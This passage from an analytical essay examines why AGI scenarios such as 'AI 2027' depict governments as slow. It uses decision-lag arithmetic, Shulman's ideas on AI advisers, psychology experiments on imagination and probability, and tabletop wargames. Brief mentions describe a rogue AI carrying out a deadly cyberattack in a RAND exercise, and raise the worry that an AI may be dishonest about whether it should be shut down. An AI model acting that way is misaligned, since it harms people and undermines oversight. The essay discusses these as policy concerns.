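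The research speed-up measures the pace of AI research and is separate from the speed-up in the agency's staff work. If both are 50, AI research advances by 324 days while the agency decides, with 300 of them during the six days of fixed steps and 24 during the staff work. If both rise to 200, research still advances by 24 days during the staff work, because that work shrinks as fast as research accelerates, but it advances by 1,200 days, or more than three years, during the fixed steps. As AI improves, more research therefore happens during each fixed day, which is an example of MacAskill and Moorhouse's uneven acceleration.

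However, the agency's rules can be waived or changed. Emergency powers might let it skip the notice period, and a legislature could even let an AI make the decision. The table gives the total time in days.

| Rules | Fixed days (F) | Without AI | s = 10 | s = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | 30 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| No notice period | 3 | 27 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| No notice period, and an AI decides | 0 | – | 2.4 | 0.5 |
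| Normal, with ten times as much material | 24 | 264 | 48 | 28.8 |

The three days of notice give the company a chance to show that the agency has the facts wrong. Dropping the notice period saves only a tenth of the agency's time without AI, but almost half with an AI speed-up of 50. Pressure to abolish such steps would probably grow as AI improved, even if they were as useful as ever.

The last row drops the assumption that the amount of work stays the same. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that AI may lead rival lawyers to produce more. Computers could have made it cheaper to exchange documents before a trial, but litigators used the growing number of digital files to drive up their opponents' costs. One trade association estimates that parties hand over more than 1,000 pages for every page a court eventually sees.

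If the company and its critics send the agency ten times as much material, AI can process it in less than five days. But if the officials insist on reading ten times as much themselves, their two days become 20, and the decision takes almost as long as it did before AI. Curl and colleagues expect judges who face that much material either to take longer or to delegate more to assistants, which would make their rulings worse. Amodei wants anyone facing government action to have AI at least as capable as the government's. This is fair, but it would also help them write longer objections, which might add to the material officials have to read.

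The formula is least accurate where an institution makes decisions on a fixed schedule. In the earlier invented story, the regulator would have voted on 5 May regardless of whether its AI adviser took a day or a minute to draft the order.

### Advice good enough to change the rules

Carl Shulman thinks AI could improve government enormously, because much of governing consists of reading, forecasting and judging. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described what trustworthy AI advisers might have done at each stage of the COVID-19 pandemic.

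| Stage | What went wrong, in Shulman's account | What an adviser would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | Governments spent too little on a known risk | Shown that spending tens of billions of dollars a year was worthwhile |
| First cases in Wuhan | Local officials may have kept bad news from their superiors | Told both levels what served the country, and protected officials who followed the advice from blame |
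| Testing in the United States | The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) blocked other tests while its own failed | Warned the President that the delay would hurt his chances of re-election |
| Vaccine trials | Regulators went home for the weekend when they could have decided three days earlier | Identified each delay and who could end it |
| Buying vaccines | European governments haggled over the price | Shown that they were losing $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved |

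Little of this depends on faster analysis. Most of the delays that Shulman describes after the outbreak began, including the weekend break and the CDC's control over testing, came from choices or rules that someone in charge could have changed. His advisers would speed government up mainly by finding these and giving a leader a reason and political cover to remove them. In the formula, they would reduce F as well as A/s. This answers the argument about institutional schedules better than the promise of quicker drafting does, but only where someone has the authority to change the schedule, as a president does when overruling the CDC but not when an election is due.

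One of Wiblin's objections to Shulman was that some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments, however intelligent the adviser. Shulman replied that some people already forecast such things better than others, so forecasting them is a skill. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams using simple software at forecasting events such as elections. If so, the President's AI adviser would not know much more about his electoral chances than a good human team does. Cheap advice of that quality in every government office could still be valuable.

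Wiblin also objected that politics is about power, so an opposition party could ask its own AI adviser how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman answered that most people would find this horrible, and that if even 5% of voters switched sides because of honest AI assessments, the political effect could be enormous. But he accepted that politicians already create failures and let voters blame someone else. His answer works only if voters believe the AI that tells them who was responsible.

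Shulman calls this kind of trust in AI advice a potentially "critical linchpin". A politician who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI has reason to doubt the answer. Shulman suggests that rival parties each train an AI to make accurate predictions, then examine its internal workings to find out what it really expects. If the left's and the right's AIs consistently agreed, people who don't understand the technology would have a reason to believe them, just as they can believe in plate tectonics because geologists of every religion accept it. Leaders would not have to wait for everyone else, because they could rely on AIs that their own allies had built or checked.

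In the 30-day example, if the agency's staff checked a quarter of the AI's work by hand, this would add six days and bring the total to 12.5. If they repeated all of its work, the decision would take 30.5 days, slightly longer than with no AI at all. At these speeds, making the AI ten times faster would hardly help, and an agency would gain more from an AI it could trust.

Governments have to build most of their trust in AI advisers before an urgent decision arises. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), wants AIs to build a track record on important real-world questions. He also proposes a non-partisan agency that would use AI to inform the government or review how other departments use it. He worries as much about too much trust as about too little, and notes that people may support a new method while they expect it to agree with them, then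 oppose it once they learn that it doesn't. A government would therefore do well to agree on how to check its AI advisers before they say anything controversial.

A good record may not be enough to justify trusting an AI with the decisions that matter most in these scenarios. An AI that has been right about hospital budgets for two years has not shown that it will be honest about whether it should be shut down, and a company may replace its models every few months. OpenBrain's researchers face this problem of trust when they need Agent-3's help to judge Agent-4. Shulman accepts that his proposals depend on solving alignment and making AI honest, so credible AI advisers might speed up vaccine policy long before anyone could safely rely on them in a dispute about AI.

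### When rivals do not wait

Another reply is that slow institutions will lose to fast ones. Kulveit and colleagues make this argument about companies and governments, and Shulman makes it about armies. In a world with thousands or millions of robots for every person, he says, keeping AI out of the security forces would be "pretty close to just disarmament and banning war". A country could safely keep AI out only if its rivals did the same and something stopped them from cheating.

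Rivalry could force a government to delegate to an AI it did not trust, because it might fear a rival's AI more. OpenBrain's leaders reason roughly this way when they leave Agent-4 running. Shulman's conditions for automated security forces are much stricter. The AIs would have to refuse illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, and competing political factions would have to test them jointly and approve their goals by a large majority. A race would leave those factions less time to agree. Rivalry is therefore a good reason to expect faster decisions, but it doesn't make them more trustworthy.

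Competition does not speed up every institution. Two companies in a lawsuit may both use AI to work as fast as they can, but neither can hurry the judge, who loses nothing by being slower than another judge. This makes scenarios in which armies and companies delegate quickly to AI while courts and election authorities keep their old pace more believable than those in which everyone speeds up together. Legislatures probably fall in between, since countries compete with one another but only a country's own parliament can pass its laws.

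### Which delays would remain

A writer who wants a slow institution in a post-AGI world has five main causes to choose from.

| Cause | Would it survive good AI advisers? | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Human attention | Yes, as long as people decide | Giving people fewer matters to decide, or delegation |
| Need for consent | Yes, where interests really conflict | Compensation, or agreement in advance |
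| Physical delay | Yes, though new methods may shorten it | Stockpiles, parallel work, better experiments |
| Lack of trust | Until people can check the advice | Audits by rival parties, a long record |
| Legal procedure | Only while people keep the rule | A waiver, a new law or a constitutional amendment |

Human attention and consent are the most durable causes of delay, because removing them altogether would mean people no longer governed. Institutions can still use both more sparingly, as Congress does in *AI 2040* by voting only once on the formula for the citizen's dividend. Physical delays would also persist, but each one needs its own explanation. If factories need a year, that is a reason for a treaty to take effect slowly, but not for diplomats to spend a year discussing it.

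Distrust of AI could last a long time or disappear fairly quickly, depending on whether researchers find reliable ways to check what an AI believes. A scenario that relies on this distrust should describe which checks people have tried and why they remain unconvinced. Otherwise it is hard to explain why officials ignore an adviser that everyone else in the story uses.

Procedure is the easiest cause of delay to change, but some procedures protect the people a decision affects. A 30-day comment period gives them time to read a proposal and object to it. If AI could explain the proposal to each of them and collect their objections in an afternoon, three days might serve the same purpose. Abolishing the period would then save only three more days, and people would lose their chance to object.

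Some rules are also much harder to change than others. Shulman suggests that countries might need more frequent elections and very fast judicial review if technology accelerated tenfold or a hundredfold. Wiblin points out that a majority in the British Parliament could call an early election, while the United States would probably need a constitutional amendment to do so. An amendment has fixed steps, including votes in Congress and ratification by three-quarters of the states. If the intelligence explosion lasts only a year, a rule that takes longer to change is effectively as fixed as a physical delay, unless people start changing it beforehand.

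## Experiments on how people imagine change and unfamiliar worlds

There are good reasons to depict a slow parliament in a post-AGI story, but an author may do so out of habit, without having considered them. Psychologists have measured how people extrapolate growth, invent creatures and judge stories about the future. Some of their results support the habit explanation much better than others.

### Underestimating compounding growth

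Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when each increase builds on the last. In classic experiments from 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the start of a fast-growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. The series followed y = e^(bx), where b is the growth rate and x is the number of steps. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, report that people typically behaved as if b were less than a fifth of its real size, apart from a small upward correction. Something that doubles every year is 1,024 times as big after ten years, but someone who used a fifth of the true b would expect it to be four times as big.

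In the 1978 paper, showing people more of the series did not help. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found much smaller errors when the series was inverted so that people extrapolated a fall, and about a quarter of those who worked with numbers got it right. A scenario could likewise give the time that a year's worth of research takes: 243 days at a research speed-up of 1.5, 37 days at 10, and a week at 50.

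Exponential growth bias seems to cost people money. American surveys in the 1970s and 1980s asked households to estimate the total they would repay on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and then the interest rate that implied. A total of $1,200 implies about 35% a year, because the borrower owes less each month, but somebody who overlooks this will say 20%. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that more biased households borrowed more, saved less, used financial advice more and gained more from it. This is a correlation, and people who misjudge interest may be bad with money in other ways. But Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, note that more biased households did not have more or less long-term debt relative to income, which is what Stango and Zinman's model had predicted. General carelessness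 would not obviously produce that pattern.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) describes three online studies that tested this correction with Americans in the second half of March 2020.

| Study | What participants did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guessed the number of American cases on each of the past five days | Guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two; they understated growth by 45.7% |
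| 2 | Guessed past cases, some after a three-sentence reminder that cases were doubling every three days | The reminder partly corrected the guesses and raised support for social distancing |
| 3 | Learned the current number and the doubling time, then predicted cases 15 days ahead, either in one jump or in five three-day steps | Final estimates were 173% higher with the steps, and support for distancing rose again |

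Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed, and Lammers and colleagues suggest that this one worked because people were frightened and the news covered the subject heavily. Fear alone did not correct the bias, however. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports that 122 people who each extrapolated 20 graphs during the epidemic still greatly underestimated the growth, especially on linear scales and at later stages of an outbreak.

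Mathematical training doesn't reliably prevent exponential growth bias either, according to research reviewed by Lammers and colleagues. But the bias doesn't describe *AI 2027* well. AI Futures Project simulated the research speed-up instead of guessing it, and arrived at a 50-fold speed-up by September 2027. A writer with a strong growth bias would have made AI progress too slow. The scenario's month-by-month narration also resembles the five-step method that worked in the third COVID study. An author who keeps Congress at its present pace is not underestimating exponential growth, because nobody has shown that the pace of Congress grows exponentially.

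The bias could still affect a scenario if its author calculates how fast AI improves but estimates by feel what this does to an official's workload. Suppose an oversight committee has five matters to decide in January, and the number doubles every month. By October it has 2,560. An author who intuitively uses a fifth of the exponent will picture about 17, and will depict the committee as busy when it should be too overloaded to function. The scenarios don't count the matters waiting for a decision, so readers can't check whether this happened.

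Growth bias may be more useful as an explanation of officials inside the stories. Lammers and colleagues give the example of President Trump, who in early 2020 kept pointing to the low number of American infections. A fictional president who sees one alarming AI incident a month could make the same mistake, and an author who included this would be giving a cause for the delay. That cause would not last once good AI advisers exist. If three sentences on a screen can shift people's estimates, an adviser the president trusts could probably shift the president's at least as much.

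### Animals from other planets

When people invent things, they keep the features of things they know, which psychologists call structured imagination. In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to invent and draw animals from a distant planet. They drew creatures with two matching sides, sense organs and limbs, even when Ward told them to use their wildest imagination.

Ward's group later repeated the task with 71 American students, who had to imagine a planet very different from Earth. Almost all of their creatures (99%) had at least one familiar sense organ, 97% had at least one familiar type of limb, and 91% were symmetrical. When asked what had influenced them, 63% of the students named a particular Earth animal. Judges rated those students' creatures less original than the rest, at 3.2 versus 4.3 on a seven-point scale.

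Students also had to invent tools for intelligent aliens. Some were told that the aliens had no limbs, which should have ruled out most ordinary tools. Yet 72% of this group started from a real tool, compared with 64% of those who knew nothing about the aliens' bodies. Tools for the limbless aliens were less likely to have a handle (23%, compared with 73% of the others), and many had a mouthpiece or harness instead.

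At the June 2028 summit in *AI 2027*, human diplomats still do the talking, but with earpieces and laptops. This looks much like a hammer with a mouthpiece, a familiar tool with a new part added. The scenario goes further a month later, when the AIs take over the talks. Its Oversight Committee, though, still handles its new subject matter in an entirely traditional way, by hearing evidence and voting.

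This makes structured imagination a better candidate than growth bias for explaining why the scenarios keep committees and elections. Growth bias should make authors underestimate all growth, including the AI's. Structured imagination allows an author to be very inventive about one thing while leaving the rest of the world familiar. Ward's group suggests that inventing takes so much effort that people have little attention left to reject the first example that comes to mind. The students with limbless aliens spent their effort on adapting the tool. AI Futures Project spent much of its effort on the technical forecasts, so any surviving defaults were likely to be in the politics.

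When 30 other students listed the first 20 tools they could think of, 28 included a hammer, which was also the most common starting point for imagined alien tools. How quickly and how often an example came to mind predicted its use better than how typical people judged it to be. For an American writer on government, the first examples to come to mind are presumably the White House, Congress or a new committee. A standing rule that triggers automatically, or a panel of citizens chosen by lot, would come to mind later.

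People also tend to copy from examples they have just seen. Engineers who designed spill-proof cups, or measuring devices for blind people, borrowed from sample designs even when they were told not to. Their expertise did not prevent this, and Ward found Earth-like features in the creatures of science fiction authors too. Scenario authors read one another's work closely, which may help explain why the competing-AIs scenario ends so much like *AI 2027*.

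Some instructions do reduce the effect. In *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, Ward and Sifonis (1997) divided 105 college students into three groups and asked one group to imagine animals "wildly different" from those on Earth. Their animals had symmetry, senses and limbs as often as those of students given no special instructions, but these features varied more, especially in number. A comparable political scenario would keep the legislature but give it five chambers. In a later test, 203 students imagined fruit. Of those given no special instructions, 66% relied on a real fruit or something like it, compared with 62% of those told to be creative and 48% of those told not to feel bound by what fruit is like on Earth.

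In other experiments by Ward and colleagues, people invented more novel creatures when asked to think about the planet's conditions and what an animal needs to survive there, instead of about particular animals. This approach translates well to institutions. An author could start with what a government has to do when AI is moving fast, which includes finding out what happened, hearing objections and getting the losers to accept the result. The author could then ask what sort of body could do this in the time available, which might still be a committee.

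The laboratory task exaggerates the habit somewhat. Asking for "an animal" already means asking for something like a dog or a fish, and some of the instructions also required a drawing that a stranger could recognise. Scenarios face similar pressure because they have to be readable. The LessWrong reviewer's remark about relatable worlds would then be more about what authors do for their readers than about what authors can imagine.

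Nobody can say the students' drawings are wrong. Eyes have evolved many times on Earth, so animals on a bright planet may well have them. Voting may be like eyes, because any group of equals that disagrees needs some way to decide. A two-year term in the House of Representatives is more like having five fingers, an inherited number that could have been different, although a constitution can preserve such a number for centuries. *AI 2027* does more than the students did, because its footnote on Congress gives reasons for a familiar feature.

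### Why a detailed story feels likely

Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more probable. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but did not affect how many wins they predicted.

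Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this made it seem no more likely to them than imagining it alone did. A writer who spends weeks on scenes of a deadlocked Congress, or of a president who acts overnight, might therefore come to think that outcome more likely without having found any new reason for it.

In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested how added detail affects judgments of probability. Two things can never be more likely to happen together than either is on its own, so P(A and B) ≤ P(B). But people often judge A and B together to be more likely than B alone when A looks like a cause of B. Different people saw the short and long versions of each forecast below. The figures are geometric means, a kind of average that limits the effect of a few very high guesses.

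| Who judged | Short version | Estimate | Version with a cause added | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 245 students | A flood somewhere in North America drowns more than 1,000 people in 1983 | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| 115 participants at a forecasting congress | America and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations | 0.47% |
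| The same congress | American oil consumption falls by 30% in 1983 | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

Of the participants in these experiments, those at the Istanbul congress were the most like scenario authors. Most were professional analysts and many had used scenarios in their work, but adding the invasion as a cause still more than tripled their probability estimate. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start with the chance of the effect if the cause occurs, which can be high, and don't lower it enough to account for the chance that the cause never occurs.

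This is a problem for anyone who judges a scenario by whether it gives reasons. "Congress passes no AI law in 2027" has to be at least as likely as "secrecy keeps Congress uninformed, and it passes no AI law in 2027", but many readers will probably find the second a better forecast. Giving a lasting cause makes the slowness a reasoned constraint without making it more probable. The effect also doesn't favour slowness in particular, because a scenario in which a hospital disaster pushes Congress to pass a law within two months has the same appeal.

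The forum essay *Conjunction Fallacy* applies the finding to futurists in general and asks readers how many details their favourite one adds. That question is fair to ask of a forecast but less damaging to a planning aid that assigns no probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman themselves accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating likelihood, which they say "can be highly misleading". They argue that a story built from likely steps makes its ending look likely, while a careful plan can fail in many ways that each look unlikely. Eli Lifland makes much the same point with arithmetic about unlikely events.

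Later replications support part of this work. Leung, Wong and colleagues ran a study on 1,032 people, with the design and analysis preregistered. They used a problem about an imaginary woman, Linda, whose description leads people to judge "bank teller and feminist" more likely than "bank teller". The effect held for Linda but apparently not for a second character, James. Neither problem involves a forecast, so the study is stronger evidence for the general error than for the Istanbul result.

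Carroll's experiments have less support. The *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* list in FORRT's online atlas of replication attempts contains 58 studies but not Carroll's, though the atlas may just be incomplete. *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events* (Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau, 2022) reports a related result. Repeatedly imagining a future event increased people's belief that it would happen, but only when they were uncertain to begin with. The paper's first experiment had 32 participants. A later paper by Garcia Jimenez and colleagues describes this belief as depending largely on how well an event fits what people know about their own lives. Few people know from experience how a legislature would behave after AGI, so it may be the kind of uncertain event for which repetition matters.

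*Imagine Before You Decide* (2025) found that people were more likely to choose an option after picturing it, and warned policymakers that their own mental simulations could push them toward one option. It is still unclear whether picturing several options cancels the effect. An official who has read five stories in which the legislature is useless and none in which it copes might turn to executive action sooner, though nobody has tested this.

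### A direct test of the charge

None of these experiments tested scenario authors on institutions. The students who imagined aliens had no stake in being right, while AI Futures Project ran tabletop exercises and asked people in Washington what they expected. The findings make it plausible that some familiar committees appear in the scenarios out of unexamined habit, but they don't show which ones, and a familiar committee may also be a correct prediction.

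A better experiment would test whether writers' stories follow a given set of rules. It could use the safety agency from the earlier arithmetic, which takes 30 days to reach a decision, including six days for fixed steps. The agency would belong to an invented country with a one-chamber parliament that can call an election at any time. Every writer would start with the same dangerous model and the same research speed-up, and would write a dated story about what the country does. The background material would describe the agency's procedure in ordinary prose, among other facts, so that the task did not look like an arithmetic problem.

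The experimenters would then randomly assign half the writers to read that the agency has no AI adviser, and the other half to read that it has one that does the staff's work 50 times faster and that officials have thoroughly checked and trust. Within each half, some writers, also chosen at random, would have to give a cause for every delay of more than a day before settling on any dates. The experimenters would recruit American and British writers. Coders who did not know which instructions a writer had received would record the decision lag and any institution the writer added to those in the background material.

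| Comparison | If writers reason from the rules | If they write from habit |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser or a trusted, fast one | The lag falls from about 30 days to about 6.5 | The lag stays near a month |
| Free writing or causes first | The lag is about the same | The lag changes once writers have to look for a cause |
| American or British writers | The stories describe the same parliament | Americans add a second chamber or midterm elections; British writers add their own customs |

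A writer might have a good reason to keep the lag at 30 days, such as the company's lawyers also having AI and using it to send the agency more documents than it can handle. Asking writers for causes would bring out such reasons, but people are good at inventing reasons afterwards. It is therefore more informative to see whether the dates change when the question comes first. Comparing nationalities helps because no writer can defend a second chamber as a prediction about a country that does not have one.

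Sample size would be a problem. The experimenters would need roughly 115 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 66% and 48% in the fruit experiment, and there may not be that many experienced writers of AI scenarios. Each writer could produce several stories about different institutions. The experimenters could also recruit professional forecasters and report their results separately from the writers'.

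Even a clear result would show only how authors come to depict an institution as slow, not whether they are right, since a habit can produce the right answer. The same writers should therefore also forecast how long real agencies will take to make a set of decisions in the coming year, including some agencies that have just begun to use AI advisers and some that have not. If the writers who ignored the adviser in the invented country also made the best forecasts about real agencies, their habit would be worth keeping.

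## Exercises in which people play governments and companies

Tabletop exercises assign the roles of president, general and chief executive to different people, some of whom have held the real jobs, whereas a writer working alone has to imagine what each would do. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) cites research that supports this approach. Both experts and novices predicted decisions in conflicts very poorly when researchers only asked them to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Groups who acted out the roles against one another came much closer to the actual decisions. This is evidence that exercises can show which decisions people reach, but they are worse at showing how long people take, because the designers choose how fast the game's calendar moves.

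### Roles, turns and the clock

RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs a series of short exercises about crises involving AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of senior officials who advise the President. An expert briefs them on the crisis, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion and asks what they would recommend. The scenario then jumps forward in time, the expert reports what has happened since, usually something worse, and the committee meets again.

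Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Cambridge and elsewhere have developed since 2018, is closer to a board game. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, every team picks two policy actions and divides its AI researchers among projects without knowing what the others are doing. A facilitator then works out the results, sometimes with dice.

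AI Futures Project's game puts about a dozen people around a table. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler recalls people playing a President and a chief of staff, and one man representing the whole AI safety community. Adler played the AI, which improved at the pace described in *AI 2027*.

Turns in these games cover very different lengths of time. The last column of the table shows how much human-pace research would fit into one turn if research ran 10 times faster, counting a "few months" as three.

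| Exercise | Playing time | Game time per turn | Research per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's Robot Insurgency | About an hour per turn | One week | 10 weeks |
| AI Futures Project's game | 30 minutes per turn | A few months | 2.5 years |
| Intelligence Rising | Four to five hours per game | Two years | 20 years |

In Intelligence Rising, a government cannot respond to a company's breakthrough until the next turn, which may be two years later in game time. It gets two policy actions a turn, an average of one a year. Real governments do far more, so each action has to represent a whole programme. The designers set this limit, which also applies to companies, to make players prioritise. The decision lag in a log of the game therefore comes from the rules and is not a forecast of real delays.

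The time limit in RAND's game has the opposite effect. The committee must make a recommendation within about an hour of hearing the news, and the game leaves out the months an agency might need to carry it out.

### What players ask for in a crisis

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another RAND exercise. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

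Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and sought ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about the larger strategy. Those who mainly feared falling behind wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about safety would have given up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

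Both sides first had to judge whether the technical claims were true. Players wanted the government to have two things that a committee cannot create during a two-hour meeting: the ability to assess quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage, and an agreed way of working with the companies.

How fast players wanted to move depended on their view of AGI. Those who believed that whoever reached it first would benefit most favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant "short-circuiting" the government's usual processes. This fits the view that procedure is the easiest cause of delay to remove, at least when officials are frightened enough. The exercise doesn't show whether they would have succeeded, since no player had to find the legal authority or face a lawsuit.

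In Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025, missing information held players back even more. A huge cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the committee does not know whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI is responsible. The best responses conflict, because America can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help to contain an AI. Players therefore looked for "no-regret" moves that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. A week later in the game, players learn that AI agents carried out the attack and have since spread around the world.

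This is a reasoned constraint, and a good AI adviser might reduce it by tracing the attack sooner. Smith and colleagues suggest giving players that ability in future runs, which would come close to testing whether better analysis leads to faster decisions. Players might still have reason to distrust an AI's answer when the suspect is another AI. They also wanted things that analysis alone could not supply, including a back channel to China and communications that a rogue AI had not compromised.

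RAND built the series on an assumption about how quickly policy gets made. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop through crises, and think the government is unlikely to rely mainly on policies made in advance. Every session opens with the crisis already under way, so the sessions can't test whether they are right.

A Canadian exercise also led to a call for earlier preparation. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, gathered about 30 people in Ottawa for a day. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five scenarios for 2030 that the group considered, from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody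 controls. Its main recommendation is that governments start preparing now, including for AGI within five years.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota also write in their introduction that AI is outpacing government responses, but the workshop took this as a premise and did not measure it. Their list of dangers is more informative about tempo. It includes national decline because a country adopts AI too slowly, and the gradual displacement of people from decision-making because a country adopts it too much. Workshop participants suggested that governments limit AI in areas such as nuclear launch, or limit how quickly it takes over tasks. Doing so would deliberately keep some decisions slow. The report warns that AGI could be only one or two years away, but it came out in 2026, at least nine months after the workshop.

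### Why governments in the games fall behind

Of these exercises, the game Intelligence Rising provides the most detail on slow governments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, and describe government policy in them as "reactive and slow". Even when companies were automating jobs on a large scale or closing in on the most advanced AI, some government players were still working on misinformation and data governance. Global stability, scored out of ten, typically fell from seven to two or three by the fourth turn.

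Part of this result comes from the design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight. They also made the technology advance faster than they themselves expected. They did this mainly to make players consider that progress might be quick, but in a footnote they add the practical reason that the geopolitical situation would stay relatively familiar throughout, which saved them from having to imagine changed institutions. They made this choice knowingly, but a player who finds the usual presidents and elections in the game has no way of knowing that.

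Players' choices within those rules are better evidence. They could have acted early but mostly didn't, even after several rounds of dealing with problems the companies had caused. In some games a government took strong action on AI safety at the start and then turned to other goals. American players were often preoccupied with elections, which the game holds every second turn. No team about to deploy the most advanced AI chose to wait because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

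Government players also ran short of ideas. The facilitators concluded that outside experts should advise governments early, and in 2023 they added a "policy tree" based on research into AI governance. They excluded games with the tree from their analysis. Comparing games with and without the tree could show whether government players act sooner when given a list of options, as the experiments on structured imagination suggest they would.

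Congress hardly slows decisions in Intelligence Rising. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require an extra check to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. The attempt still succeeds or fails within the turn, so Congress can block a policy but not delay it for months.

All these findings rest on the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge these limits, and nothing suggests that they invented the pattern, but they probably expected to see it.

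Some designers tell players how slowly to act, so a team that takes a long time to decide is following instructions. In a Contrary Research game set in a world inspired by *AI 2027*, the briefing for the American government lists speed among the team's weaknesses: "your OODA loop is months; the AI labs operate in weeks". (OODA is a military abbreviation for observe, orient, decide and act.)

Agreement between AI Futures Project's games and *AI 2027* doesn't independently confirm either, because the games informed the scenario's politics and the scenario now sets the pace of AI in the games. The starting date also matters. In one variant, which begins about nine months before superintelligence, China has an unusually capable government determined to prevent both an AI catastrophe and American dominance. If each round covers three months, China has three chances to act. It failed in that game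 largely because it had little leverage over the United States, and a start two years earlier would have given it more time to gain some.

Role-play can also correct the mistake Eli Lifland described, of always choosing the most likely next step. Avin and colleagues prevented this in their early games with a rule of thumb that about one in ten of a player's actions should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening. Scenario authors could easily apply the same rule to the governments they depict.

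### A one-in-three chance that Washington leads

A game shows what one group of players did, but not how likely a real government is to do the same. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They estimated the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AI able to make research on algorithms ten times faster, assuming that someone in the United States develops it by the end of 2035.

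Their median estimates of the chance of a government project averaged 34%. The policy experts gave a higher estimate (40%) than the forecasters (28%). All of them were very unsure, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11–61%, and hearing one another's arguments barely changed their estimates.

The other 66% includes cases in which the government is very active but does not lead the project. To count as leading it, the government has to decide when training starts and stops, and it has to acquire the finished model. A White House that received daily reports on a company's training and could halt it, but never did, would not qualify. The White House in *AI 2027* would not qualify either, because OpenBrain still controls its own training when the research speed-up reaches 10.

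The estimate also reflects both the government's slowness and its reluctance to lead a project. Participants thought AI might advance too quickly, and attract too little attention when it crossed the tenfold mark, for the government to start a successful project in time. But they also mentioned pro-market principles, a lack of expertise inside government and tight budgets, which might stop it from leading a project even if it had years to act. Better AI advisers could provide expertise and perhaps earlier warning, but they would not make a president who prefers private companies want a public project.

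The workshop also divided the 34% by type of project:

- a government-led group of laboratories: 14%
- a single private contractor: 9%
- a government laboratory: 4%
- a company that the government nationalises partway through: 4%
- a company that the government legally compels to do the work: 3%

Participants expected the government to prefer the less coercive routes. This gives some support to scenarios that leave out a sudden seizure of the leading company, though 4% is high enough to justify a separate scenario about one.

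The organisers showed participants 35 American innovations in five overlapping categories. The government had led 78% of the very expensive projects but only 23% of past AI developments, and giving all five categories equal weight produced an estimate of 59%, which is higher than the participants' total. They evidently thought AI was more likely to stay in private hands than that historical mixture implies. An author who has a company develop the first such system is choosing the outcome they considered about twice as likely, though a government-led project would also be plausible. Neither choice determines how many weeks a decision should take.

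### Who plays, and who advises them

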